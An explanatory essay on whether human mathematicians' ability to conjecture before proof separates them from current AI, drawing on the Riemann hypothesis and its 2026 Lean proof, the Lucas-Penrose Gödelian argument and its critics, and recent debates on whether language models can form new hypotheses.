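# Whether guessing mathematical truths before proof separates human mathematicians from current AI

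## What it means to guess a mathematical truth before proving it

The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about the prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann called it very probable in 1859 but did not prove it. Mathematicians kept believing it but had no proof until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released one he had found with Claude, the company's AI system.

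So a person made the guess, and a person and an AI system made the proof. Some people think this division of labour reflects a difference in ability. They think human mathematicians can sense which unproved statements are true, or which are worth stating, and AI systems cannot, however many famous theorems they prove. The division might also be due to timing, since there were no AI systems in 1859, when the guess was made.

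### The Riemann hypothesis as guess and as theorem

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for any number s above 1 is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler had observed that the same quantity equals a product with one factor for each prime, so the function carries information about the primes. In *On the Number of Prime Numbers less than a Given Quantity* (1859), Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1 and a is the real part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All its other zeros lie in the vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that they all have real part exactly 1/2, which puts them on the line up the middle of the strip.

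Riemann's formula for the number of primes below x connects the zeros to the primes. It has a smooth main term and a correction for each zero. Each correction rises and falls like a wave as x grows, and the real part of the zero determines how fast the wave's height grows. If every real part is 1/2, the heights grow roughly like the square root of x. They cannot all grow more slowly, because the zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is 1/2, so any zero to the left of that line has a partner to the right whose wave grows faster. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the main term is about 130 too high. The hypothesis limits the size of this error for every x.

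Riemann stated his hypothesis in a few lines. He estimated the number of zeros of the zeta function in the critical strip up to height T as (T/2π) log(T/2π) − T/2π, which for T = 100 gives about 28 (the true number is 29). He wrote that one finds roughly this many on the critical line, and that it is "very probable" that all of them are there. He added that a stricter proof would be desirable, but that he had put the search aside after "some fleeting futile attempts" because the next step of his investigation did not need it.

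For seventy years, readers of Riemann's paper could not tell what evidence he had for calling his conjecture "very probable". G. H. Hardy complained in the early 1900s that Riemann had only made conjectures and had proved almost nothing, a verdict that *The early historical roots of Lee-Yang theorem* (2014) calls unfair in retrospect. Carl Ludwig Siegel later found the evidence in Riemann's surviving notes in the Göttingen library. Siegel's *On Riemann's Nachlass for Analytic Number Theory* (1932) reported extensive hand calculations of zeros and a formula for computing the zeta function on the middle line that later mathematicians had only partly rediscovered. Riemann had put the lowest zero at height 14.1386, where a later calculation gave 14.1347, and the third at 25.31, against 25.01. He had also calculated a certain sum over all the zeros to twenty decimal places.

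The notes contained no approach to a proof of the hypothesis. Siegel thought Riemann had probably been guided on the number of zeros by a heuristic argument, meaning non-rigorous reasoning that gives grounds to expect a result. The leading term of the formula alone has about the right number of zeros on the line, and the later terms have steadily smaller coefficients, so one might hope that they do not change the count. In 1932 nobody knew how to prove this.

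Riemann's notes matter for any argument that uses him as its example of intuition. His hypothesis looks like a pure guess in the published paper, but the notes show that he had some calculations to support it. Siegel dismissed the legend that Riemann reached his results through grand general ideas, without needing technique. Still, a handful of computed zeros and a hopeful look at one formula are very little evidence for a claim about infinitely many cases, and the hypothesis has held for every zero checked so far.

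The 2026 proof looks very different. Alpöge released it only as code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, without a conventional paper. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counted 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that this is likely more Lean code than humans had ever written. Within five days, a group at Anthropic, also using Claude, had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines.

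The human contribution continued after the guess. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a report in Quanta Magazine that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, whereas most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a single prompt. Alpöge chose which analogy to pursue and steered the work towards it, and near the end Claude proposed steps that astonished him. A long proof contains many intermediate statements, and a person or a machine has to suggest each one before it can be proved. So "the human guessed and the machine proved" is true of the hypothesis itself but greatly oversimplifies how the proof was developed.

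### Conjecture, proof and counterexample

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone puts forward as probably true without a proof, and it is precise enough to establish in advance what would make it false. For example, the hunch that primes thin out in an orderly way becomes a conjecture when stated as "the number of primes below x, divided by x/log x, approaches 1 as x grows." Carl Friedrich Gauss made this conjecture as a young man, and Jacques Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin proved it independently in 1896, using ideas from Riemann's paper, as the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Riemann's 1859 Manuscript* recounts.

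A proof is a finite chain of logical steps that leads to a statement from axioms, the assumptions that mathematicians accept at the outset. A counterexample is an object for which a general statement fails, and one is enough to disprove the statement. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, says that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. A single nontrivial zero off the line would disprove it, but finding a trillion zeros on the line could not prove it, because infinitely many would remain unchecked.

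Until mathematicians prove a hunch, they can only judge whether it is true. This judgement is usually called intuition, which here means a judgement made without a conscious chain of reasoning. Intuitions can be wrong, and a person may have one after years of reasoning about related problems.

### Turing on intuition and ingenuity

Three years after working out what a computing machine can and cannot do, Alan Turing wrote in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939) that mathematical reasoning combines "two faculties, which we may call intuition and ingenuity". Intuition produces spontaneous judgements, which are often but not always correct. Mathematicians use ingenuity to arrange propositions or drawings so that a proof relies less on intuition, and only on intuitions that are hard to doubt.

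A school example shows the roles of intuition and ingenuity. The first few odd numbers add up to squares: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Most people feel at once that this pattern will continue forever. That feeling is intuition, and it goes far beyond the three sums that support it. Arranging the numbers as dots shows why the pattern continues. Three dots wrapped in an L around a single dot make a 2 × 2 square, and five more wrapped around that make a 3 × 3 square. Each new L needs two more dots than the last, so each new odd number fits exactly. Choosing that picture took ingenuity. Seeing that the L fits still takes intuition, but it is a small step that nobody could seriously get wrong.

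Turing's own purpose was more technical. Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that no fixed set of rules of the usual kind proves every truth of arithmetic, so some judgements have to come from outside any given set. Turing wanted to isolate those judgements, so he removed the need for ingenuity. Given unlimited time, a machine can reach any provable theorem by listing every proof that the rules permit. Only intuition remains, and the paper describes each intuitive step as "a judgment that a particular proposition is true".

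Turing's notion of intuition is narrower than what people usually admire in Riemann. It covers judging whether a given proposition is true, but doesn't explain how someone came up with the proposition.

### Generating, assessing and selecting

When people discuss mathematical intuition, they often conflate three tasks: generation (producing a candidate statement), assessment (judging how likely it is to be true), and selection (judging whether it is worth studying).

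A person can be good at generating conjectures but bad at judging whether they are true or worth stating. A student who enjoys tabulating formulas might notice that n² + n + 41 gives 41, 43, 47, 53, 61, all of them prime. The student tries every n from 0 to 39, finds a prime each time, and announces that the formula always gives primes. The student did well to find such a striking pattern, which few people would have noticed, but assessed it poorly. When n is 41, every term is a multiple of 41, so the value can't be prime, and the student could have seen this without computing anything. The formula first fails at n = 40, where the value is 41 × 41. The same student might next propose that no prime above 5 ends in the digit 5, which is true but not worth stating.

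Riemann came up with his hypothesis and assessed it correctly, but he put it aside because he didn't need it for his work at the time. Later mathematicians made it the most famous open problem in their subject.

A short program can print vast numbers of formulas of a given shape, and some of them will be true. So when people say that humans have a gift for conjecture, they must mean that humans produce few candidates and that a surprising share of those are both true and worth having. A fair comparison with machines has to count every candidate on both sides, including the forgotten ones.

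### Language models, agents and proof assistants

A language model, such as Claude, is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function. During training, a computer adjusts the function's internal numbers until the function predicts well what comes next in a text. Developers usually train the model further by rewarding correct answers, until it reasons at length before answering and can use software. An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model's output starts a program or opens a file, the result comes back as new text, and the model continues until the task is finished.

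A proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs that a person or language model has written in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, regardless of how plausible the proof seems. Mathematicians could therefore accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had read from end to end.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, sets out the grounds for that acceptance. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code's final theorem is exactly the vetted statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Human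 judgement is needed mainly at the start, to decide whether the formal statement matches what Riemann meant.

Conjectures are harder to check automatically than proofs. If an agent tries a thousand arguments and 999 are wrong, Lean rejects the bad ones and little is lost. But Lean cannot assess whether an unproved statement is probably true, and a failed search for a proof does not show that the statement is false. A computer can rule out some bad guesses by finding counterexamples, but somebody has to judge the rest. This is one reason AI systems might have become good at proving sooner than at conjecturing, even if the two abilities are not deeply different.

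### Three strengths of the separation claim

The separation claim is that humans can use intuition to generate conjectures and AI systems cannot. People make three versions of this claim, which differ in strength and need quite different evidence.

The claim that no machine can have the ability to guess mathematical truths before proving them covers every possible computer program, including future ones. Poor results from today's systems lend it almost no support, since a better program might come along. It needs an argument of principle, and the best-known candidates start from Gödel's theorem. Such an argument also has to show that human brains are not subject to the limit it identifies for machines. A single machine that plainly had the ability would refute the claim.

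One claim is that AI systems of the present design, meaning language models trained on text, with their later training and tools, cannot have this ability. Some hold that such a system recombines what it has read and cannot perform abduction, the inference to a new hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact. The relevant evidence includes what this kind of training can produce and how the models' abilities change over time. A failure that persisted while models grew much larger and better at everything else would support the claim. One good conjecture from a language model would count heavily against it, provided that the conjecture was not already in the training text and no user had supplied it in the prompt.

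**Present systems do it worse.** This comparison needs a date, since it could be true in December 2026 and false a year later. Anecdotes are weak evidence for or against it, because a person or a system can make one brilliant conjecture and still guess badly on average. A better test would give people and systems the same starting material, keep judges from knowing who proposed each conjecture, and count the failed conjectures as well as the successful ones.

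The claim that no machine can have the ability implies that no language model can, which in turn implies that present language models are worse than people at it. A finding that present models conjecture as well as mathematicians do would therefore refute all three claims. A finding that they do worse would establish only the last, although people often offer it as evidence for the other two.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis tests none of them directly. Alpöge and Claude started from a statement that was 167 years old, so no AI system could have guessed it first.

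## The view that human insight is beyond any algorithm

The broadest version of the separation claim covers every possible machine. It rests on Gödel's theorem of 1931, so its defenders could accept the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis without changing their minds. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas gave the argument its best-known form in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Gödel himself had drawn a more cautious conclusion in 1951.

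### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so explicit that a computer could check any proof in it. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In his first incompleteness theorem, Gödel showed how to write down, for each consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, a true statement G about whole numbers that F does not prove.

Gödel gave every statement and every proof in F a code number. A calculation can then determine whether one number codes a proof of the statement coded by another. He constructed G so that it amounts to "no number codes a proof of statement number g", where g is the code number of G itself. If F proved G, some number would code that proof. F includes enough arithmetic to do the calculation, so it would also prove that such a number exists. That is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. If F is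 consistent, it therefore does not prove G, and since this is what G states, G is true.

Adding the axiom "F is consistent" to F gives a stronger system that can prove G. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that F, if consistent, cannot prove this axiom itself. The stronger system still has its own true statement that it cannot prove.

### From the theorem to the mind

A mathematician could put the argument like this:

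1. Suppose that a formal system F captures everything I can establish in arithmetic.
2. If F is consistent, its Gödel statement G is true, but F does not prove it.
3. I can see that G is true.
4. So I can establish something that F does not prove, and F does not capture everything I can establish after all.

The argument is meant to work for any formal system F. Lucas (1961) argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that every machine corresponds to some formal system, because a machine has a definite set of starting assumptions and operations that could be written out as axioms and rules. He concluded that no machine can be a complete model of a mind.

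Adding G to the machine as an extra axiom does not defeat the argument, because the new machine has its own Gödel statement. So does a machine with a routine for adding Gödel statements forever, since the routine is itself a finite rule. Turing had objected that a person who catches out one machine in this way scores only a "petty triumph", because some other machine could give the right answer. Lucas replied that a mechanical model of the mind has to be one particular machine, so a single failure disqualifies it, however trivial the question. He was right about this, so the possibility of building a bigger machine does not refute his argument.

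### Knowing that F is consistent

The opening supposition greatly idealises people, since a real mathematician proves only a finite number of theorems and makes mistakes. Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be machines, but inconsistent ones. In ordinary logic an inconsistent system proves every statement, so it has no unprovable G. Lucas answered that human contradictions are slips, which people withdraw when they notice them, and that someone content to assert anything has "lost his mind". This fairly describes how people try to reason, but trying to remove contradictions does not guarantee that none are left. Gottlob Frege built his foundations for arithmetic with great care, and Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them.

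The second step is Gödel's theorem, which nobody disputes. Most critics attack the third, "I can see that G is true". The theorem shows only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that conditional too. To go beyond what F can prove, a person has to know that F is consistent. Putnam published this objection in 1960.

People are confident that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, and they can probably see that G is true for that system. But the F in the argument has to capture everything a mathematician could ever establish. Written out as a program, it might run to billions of lines, and nobody could read it all and confirm that it is consistent.

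In *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, Benacerraf (2003) derived a contradiction from three assumptions about a machine whose program I have in front of me: the machine can prove everything I can, I can prove that its program covers basic arithmetic, and I can prove that everything it proves is something I could prove too. Lucas rejects the first assumption. Rejecting one of the others is just as consistent, and in that case I may well be a machine but can't find out which one. Watching the output of a machine in a sealed box would not help, because nobody can construct its Gödel statement without knowing its program.

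Benacerraf also noticed that Lucas uses "prove" in two senses. The machine has to derive G from its axioms, while Lucas only has to convince himself of G by informal reasoning. Gödel's theorem does not prevent a machine from also reasoning informally, as long as it does not count the result as one of its formal proofs.

Lucas thought people could reasonably assert their own consistency on informal grounds, since thought would be impossible without assuming it. But an assumption that thought requires might still be false, and a machine could make it too. In his rejoinder, *Satan stultified* (2003), Lucas accepted Benacerraf's point that the argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematical ones. Most logicians who have written about the argument think those philosophical premises fail. Raatikainen, one of them, lists Putnam, George Boolos, Martin Davis, Solomon Feferman and Stewart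 Shapiro among the others.

### Gödel's own conclusion

In his Gibbs lecture to the American Mathematical Society on 26 December 1951, Gödel concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are "absolutely unsolvable diophantine problems". A diophantine problem asks whether an equation has solutions in whole numbers. Such a problem would be absolutely unsolvable if no human reasoning could ever settle it.

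G connects the two halves of Gödel's either/or. If some consistent machine matched the human mind exactly, its Gödel statement would be a truth that no person could establish. Mathematicians can turn that statement into a question about an equation, and that question would be the unsolvable problem. Lucas's conclusion is the first half. Reaching it requires showing that people could in principle settle every such problem, and Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think they can.

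*The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions* (2020) argues that Gödel was wrong to call even the weaker conclusion a mathematically established fact, because a theorem of pure mathematics can't settle a question about human minds without further assumptions.

### Penrose's attempts to close the gap

Penrose's main conclusion was that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. (An algorithm is sound if everything it concludes is true.) The word "knowably" leaves room for Benacerraf's possibility that people run on an algorithm they can't identify or can't check, which Penrose tried to show is implausible. In Penrose (1996), a reply to nine critics, he asked how such an algorithm could have evolved, since it would have to handle questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and these played no part in the survival of early humans. He preferred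 to think that natural selection had favoured a general, non-computational capacity for understanding. But people can do many things their ancestors never needed to do, such as read, so the lack of direct selection for set theory is weak evidence against such an algorithm.

Penrose had a different argument about AI. An artificial neural network might be too complicated for anyone to understand, but its builders would know the procedure that produced it, and Penrose thought they could use that procedure to construct a formal system open to Gödel's argument. But developers of language models know the training procedure and still can't guarantee that the next answer will be true. Penrose replied to worries of this sort that mathematical errors are correctable. That may be so, but his argument also requires somebody to know that the corrected system contains no more errors.

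In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, the logician Solomon Feferman (1995) examined Penrose's use of the theorems in detail. He found that Penrose had confused ordinary consistency with a stronger condition and used "sound" in two different senses. Feferman didn't think these errors were enough by themselves to defeat Penrose's argument. Penrose accepted the corrections, changed later printings of the book, and regretted that Feferman had not examined its central chapter.

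In his review, Feferman agreed with Penrose that a computational model of the mind was extremely implausible, but he didn't think Gödel's theorem helped to show it. He was persuaded by how mathematicians work. They find proofs by "heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration", not by generating every possible proof in turn until the right one appears. This is much closer than Gödel's theorem to what people mean by a gift for conjecture. But it is an observation about human practice in 1995, and it leaves open whether a machine could work in the same way.

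Penrose's central chapter contains a second argument, which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found more interesting than the first. It is meant to work without our knowing in advance that F is consistent. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures all my methods of proof. I trust those methods, so F is sound, and so is the system F′ that I get by adding "I am F" to it. The Gödel statement of F′ must then be true, and F′ cannot prove it. But I have just derived that statement from the supposition that I am F, and F′ should capture that kind of reasoning. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

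David Chalmers answered that a reasoner who is certain of its own soundness can run into contradiction whether or not it is a computer, so the contradiction is no evidence against computers in particular. Penrose replied that the danger disappears if the reasoner judges only statements of the form "this computation never stops". He described an imaginary, non-computational reasoner that gets every such statement right and consistently believes in its own soundness. The example shows that such a belief can be coherent, but not that mathematicians are entitled to it, because Penrose stipulated that his reasoner is never wrong.

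### Why the argument does not reach conjectures

Even if all these objections fail and Lucas and Penrose are right, their argument is about what people and machines can establish. Nobody has yet established a conjecture, and no theorem prevents a machine from guessing that G is true.

The logician Hartley Rogers had proposed something similar in the 1950s. His machine would provisionally adopt unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and drop any that led to a contradiction. Lucas objected that the machine might mistakenly adopt the negation of its own Gödel statement. He also thought that any definite rule for adopting statements would produce another formal system with its own Gödel statement.

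That second objection works only if a machine could list the statements that Rogers's machine ends up accepting, and this need not be possible for a machine that can withdraw its guesses. Some statements, including Goldbach's conjecture and G, can be put in the form "every whole number passes a certain test that a computer can carry out". A machine could begin by guessing that all statements of this form are true, test them on more and more numbers, and withdraw a guess whenever it finds a counterexample. It would eventually withdraw every false statement and never a true one, so in the long run its guesses would be exactly the true statements of this form, including the Gödel statement of every consistent system. Gödel's theorem still holds, because no one can ever tell which of the remaining guesses will be withdrawn later.

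This machine would be useless for making conjectures, because it accepts every statement until that statement is refuted. A useful conjecturer has to be right far more often before the evidence comes in. Gödel's result rules out a machine whose first guess about every such statement is correct, but human first guesses aren't always correct either.

Turing told the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). In his 1951 talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he accepted that every infallible machine must fail on some question that a mathematician could answer. But he thought mathematicians could not occasionally find an entirely new method without also making mistakes. He expected machines that imitate the mind to make mistakes too,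 and sometimes to make "new and very interesting statements". Their output would be worth attention because it would contain a higher proportion of true statements than a list of all possible statements.

Gödel's argument also involves a different skill from the one people admire in Riemann. A standard recipe produces G from the description of F, so coming up with G takes no inspiration. The person's supposed advantage is in recognising that a given statement is true, which is all Turing meant by intuition in 1939. The argument therefore concerns the assessment of statements, in one very unusual case, and not their generation or selection.

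### Understanding and consciousness

Although the argument fails, human thought might still depend on something that no computer can reproduce. Penrose held that understanding requires consciousness, and that consciousness depends on undiscovered physical processes that no computer could simulate.

Penrose expected this to show in behaviour. In his 1996 reply he wrote that sensitive enough questioning would eventually expose a computer without genuine understanding. He cited a set of chess problems by William Hartston and David Norwood, some easy for people and hard for computers and others the reverse, that had separated people from computers almost completely. He also did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could keep up the easy, intelligent-sounding conversation of the fictional robot in his book. As of December 2026, language models routinely hold such conversations, including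 about mathematics. This counts heavily against his expectation, but because he said only "eventually", a defender can still look for harder questions.

Others hold that a computer could reproduce all the outward signs of understanding and still experience nothing. Penrose discussed this position but did not share it. If it is correct, a conscious mathematician and an unconscious machine could propose the same conjectures and be right equally often, so their track records could not show which was conscious. Performance data therefore cannot refute the position, but the position also gives no reason to expect machines to guess worse than people.

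## The view that current AI cannot form new hypotheses

Language models might be unable to make new conjectures even if some other kind of machine could. The best-known case for this view is *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), which argues that language models can find patterns in data and derive conclusions from premises, but are "structurally incapable" of inventing the premises of a new theory. Tom Zahavy is a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, a system that proves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, so he was familiar with what machines can prove.

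His example was general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In August 2026, Silvère Gangloff of the University of Ostrava asked what the argument would mean for mathematics and proposed a different account of what the models lack.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

Both authors start from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who divided inference into three kinds. Peirce illustrated them with a rule ("all the beans in this bag are white"), a case ("these beans came from this bag") and a result ("these beans are white"). Each kind of inference derives one of these from the other two.

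- Deduction goes from the rule and the case to the result. You know that every bean in the bag is white, so when you take out a handful you can say that it is white without looking. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true.
- Induction goes from the case and the result to the rule. You take out several handfuls, they are all white, and you conclude that every bean in the bag is white. The next handful could prove you wrong.
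- Abduction goes from the rule and the result to the case. You find white beans on the table, next to a bag that you know contains only white beans, and guess that they came from the bag. That would explain them, but somebody may have brought them from the shop.

Zahavy widens the definition of abduction to include inferring a *new rule* that would explain a surprising result. In the bean example, you already know the rule and only have to apply it, much as a doctor matches symptoms to a known disease. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy concedes that language models can do this ordinary kind of abduction. He denies that they can do "manipulative abduction", in which a person reaches a hypothesis by acting on a real or imagined model of the world. So he claims only that language models cannot come up with an explanation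 that nobody has yet put into words.

### Einstein's leap from experience to axioms

Einstein sketched the process of discovery in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. A thinker starts from sense experience and jumps by intuition to a set of axioms, since no logical path leads to them. The thinker then deduces particular conclusions from the axioms and compares them with experience.

Zahavy thinks the history of general relativity shows that this jump is neither induction nor deduction. When Einstein began work on gravity in 1907, Newton's theory was extremely accurate. Astronomers knew of one discrepancy, a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, and blamed it on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. Developers train a neural network by adjusting it to reduce its errors, and Newton's theory left almost no error to reduce. Zahavy expects that a pattern-finding machine would have kept Newton's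 theory and added Vulcan. Deduction would not have helped either, because it has to start from axioms and can't supply new ones.

Einstein started from a thought experiment in 1907, when he realised that a person falling off a roof feels no gravity. Acceleration can also mimic gravity. If a physicist in a sealed lift accelerating steadily upwards in deep space lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor meets both at once, so they seem to fall together, as they would under gravity in a room without air. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable from inside the lift, and he made this equivalence principle a foundation of his theory. Zahavy thinks Einstein reached this principle by simulating a bodily sensation. Language models are trained on many descriptions of falling but have no bodily experience of it.

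Zahavy thinks machines could do most of the later work. In 1912 and 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann looked for equations to fit the principle. They came close to the right ones but wrongly concluded that these did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak, and lost two years. Zahavy writes that a modern language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the final equations and even find the mistake.

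For the jump itself, he recommends world models, which are AI systems that simulate an environment. In some, such as DeepMind's Genie, an AI agent can act within the simulation, so it could cut the cable of a simulated lift and observe what happens.

### Whether the leap needs a body

Developers need errors to train a model, so the point about missing errors applies to training. A trained model can still work on a question where no measurement contradicts the existing theory. Zahavy himself thinks an AI system could notice that the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations conflicts with Newton's absolute time.

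Einstein also had a surprising fact to explain. In Newton's theory, the mass that resists a push and the mass that gravity pulls on are separate quantities. Experiments had shown them to be equal to about one part in a billion, and Newton's theory gave no reason for this. Einstein's thought experiment about the lift does give one. There was no error in the data, but a striking coincidence like this is also a good starting point for abduction.

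*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) offers Max Planck as a counterexample to the claim that forming a new hypothesis requires a body. In 1900 Planck assumed that matter exchanges energy with light only in lumps of size E = hν, where ν is the light's frequency and h is a constant. This assumption started quantum theory, and he reached it by counting the ways to share out energy, without imagining any sensation. Balani and Panda write that he was trying to avoid a prediction of infinite energy. Historians usually say he was trying to derive a formula he had just fitted to new measurements, but his body plays no part in either account.

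They also report Zheng-Xin's objection, made in a public reply to Zahavy, that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum theory. This means that the imaginary lift is not the only way to reach the equations, although Feynman knew which equations he was aiming for, so his derivation does not show that he would have found them first.

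Balani and Panda believe that language models cannot form new hypotheses because being wrong has no physical consequences for them. I doubt this argument applies to mathematics, where a wrong conjecture usually does its author little harm.

Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, describes a case closer to mathematics. A model that accepts images and text received a figure from work on gravitational waves. It proposed that the work's central equations are equivalent to ones cosmologists use to map mass from the distorted images of galaxies, and then verified the match. Farmer calls this "identity abduction", the inference that two separately developed structures are the same object. He counts an episode as identity abduction only if the prompt did not supply the correspondence, the model stated it explicitly, the correspondence had a checkable consequence, and the check came after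 the guess.

An identity of this kind is effectively a mathematical conjecture. One genuine case is enough to refute the claim that all abduction needs a body, which is all Farmer claims it does. It doesn't show how often models make such guesses correctly, because there is no count of failed attempts.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that language models only appear to form hypotheses by abduction, because they learned from human texts that are full of reasoning. This claim is about how the models produce hypotheses. Like the view that machines show every outward sign of understanding but experience nothing, it gives no reason to expect the hypotheses themselves to be worse.

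Zahavy limited his proposal about world models to the physical sciences. He thinks mathematics also needs the jump, but that the simulation would take place in "the abstract landscape of formal systems". Computers already have access to that landscape, since they can calculate examples, search for counterexamples and check proofs. So if language models cannot make mathematical conjectures, the lack of a body is a poor explanation.

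### Gangloff's four sources of new mathematics

In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) looks for the explanation in how AI systems search. He identifies four ways new mathematical content has arisen, without claiming the list is complete, and thinks skill at one probably does not transfer to the others.

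Mathematicians sometimes study their own practice, which Gangloff calls reflexive mathematics. The Turing machine, for example, is Turing's 1936 description of how a human clerk calculates by following a rulebook, made exact enough that he could prove theorems about it.

Analogical mathematics borrows an idea from science. In the 1950s, mathematicians could not tell when two endless random processes, such as tossing a coin and rolling a die, were equivalent. Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai adapted entropy, a measure of disorder from physics, to tell such processes apart. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss and a fair die about 2.58 bits per roll, so the processes are not equivalent. Donald Ornstein proved in 1970 that two processes of this type with equal entropy are always equivalent.

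In problem-driven mathematics, a new concept comes out of an attempt to solve a problem. Niels Henrik Abel had shown by 1824 that no formula using roots solves every equation of degree five, but some of these equations can be solved this way. Évariste Galois explained which ones by attaching to each equation a group, a collection of ways to rearrange its solutions.

Mathematicians also connect distant fields, sometimes just by noticing that known quantities in the two fields match, and sometimes by inventing new mathematics to link them.

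Gangloff thinks current systems can do the parts of this work in which somebody has already fixed the type of thing to look for, such as a counterexample or a denser packing of spheres. Galois, however, had to introduce a new type of object. In Gangloff's account, language models recombine learned moves, which never produces a new type, and more computing power would only let them search the same space more thoroughly. He is more hopeful about analogies from science, because world models might help with those.

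### Conjectures from patterns and conjectures from goals

Gangloff also distinguishes two reasons for making a conjecture. One is an observed pattern, as with the Collatz conjecture. You start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and repeat with the result. Starting from 7, you get 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. People noticed that every number they tried eventually reached 1, and conjectured that every number does.

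In Peirce's terms this is induction, which Zahavy says AI has mastered. Riemann's guess was partly inductive too, since he generalised from a few calculated zeros. So even if Zahavy and Gangloff are both right about what language models lack, the models could still make some of the conjectures for which people admire human intuition.

Other conjectures begin with a goal. Somebody sees that a statement, if true, would deliver a result they want, and only then investigates whether it is true. Gangloff's example is the route to Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Earlier work had reduced the problem to exponents that are prime numbers p of at least 5. The rest of the argument goes like this:

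1. Suppose that the theorem is false. Then there are positive whole numbers a, b and c, with no common factor, for which aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ.
2. Use these numbers to write down the equation y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). It describes an elliptic curve, a kind of curve that number theorists already knew well.
3. The right-hand side is zero when x is 0, aᵖ or −bᵖ. The distances between these three points are aᵖ, bᵖ and aᵖ + bᵖ, which equals cᵖ. All three distances are therefore exact pth powers, which would be an astonishing coincidence.
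4. For any prime q, one can count the solutions of a curve's equation using only remainders after division by q. A curve is modular if a single, highly symmetric function called a modular form encodes these counts. Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura had conjectured that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular.
5. Gerhard Frey proposed in the 1980s that the curve in step 2 would be too strange to be modular. Ken Ribet proved a precise version of this, which he published in 1990.
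6. If all curves of this sort are modular, then Frey's curve cannot exist, and neither can a, b and c. Andrew Wiles, partly with Richard Taylor, published a proof in 1995 that covered enough curves to finish the argument.

Gangloff thinks the creative act was constructing the curve. He writes that "there was no space of candidates to search until Frey built one".

The history only partly fits Gangloff's description of a conjecture made for the sake of a goal. Yves Hellegouarch had already attached Frey's curve to solutions of Fermat's equation in the 1970s, while studying a different question. The conjecture about modular curves was about thirty years old when Frey used it, and mathematicians had reasons to believe it that had nothing to do with Fermat. The link to Fermat explains why Wiles chose to work on that conjecture, not how it was formed. Only the guess that Frey's curve is not modular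 fits the description. Frey's brilliant insight was that a known curve, a known conjecture and a famous problem fitted together, and "recombination" describes that rather well.

### Whether recombination is a limit

Gangloff concedes that he has not proved that current systems only recombine, and he calls his position a bet that could lose. He infers it from their record, since nearly all the best-known results of self-directed AI discovery he could find were examples or constructions of a kind specified in advance.

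That record is weak evidence about language models in general. Much of it comes from FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems that search for good examples of a kind of object researchers specify. These systems would return only objects of that kind even if their language models could invent other kinds.

It is also hard to define recombination so that it includes everything machines do and excludes the best human work. Gangloff accepts that every new definition is at some level "built from existing primitives". If assembling known ingredients counts as recombination, then Galois's work counts too. He built on Joseph-Louis Lagrange's study of permutations of an equation's solutions, and a modern textbook defines a group in a few lines using only sets and functions.

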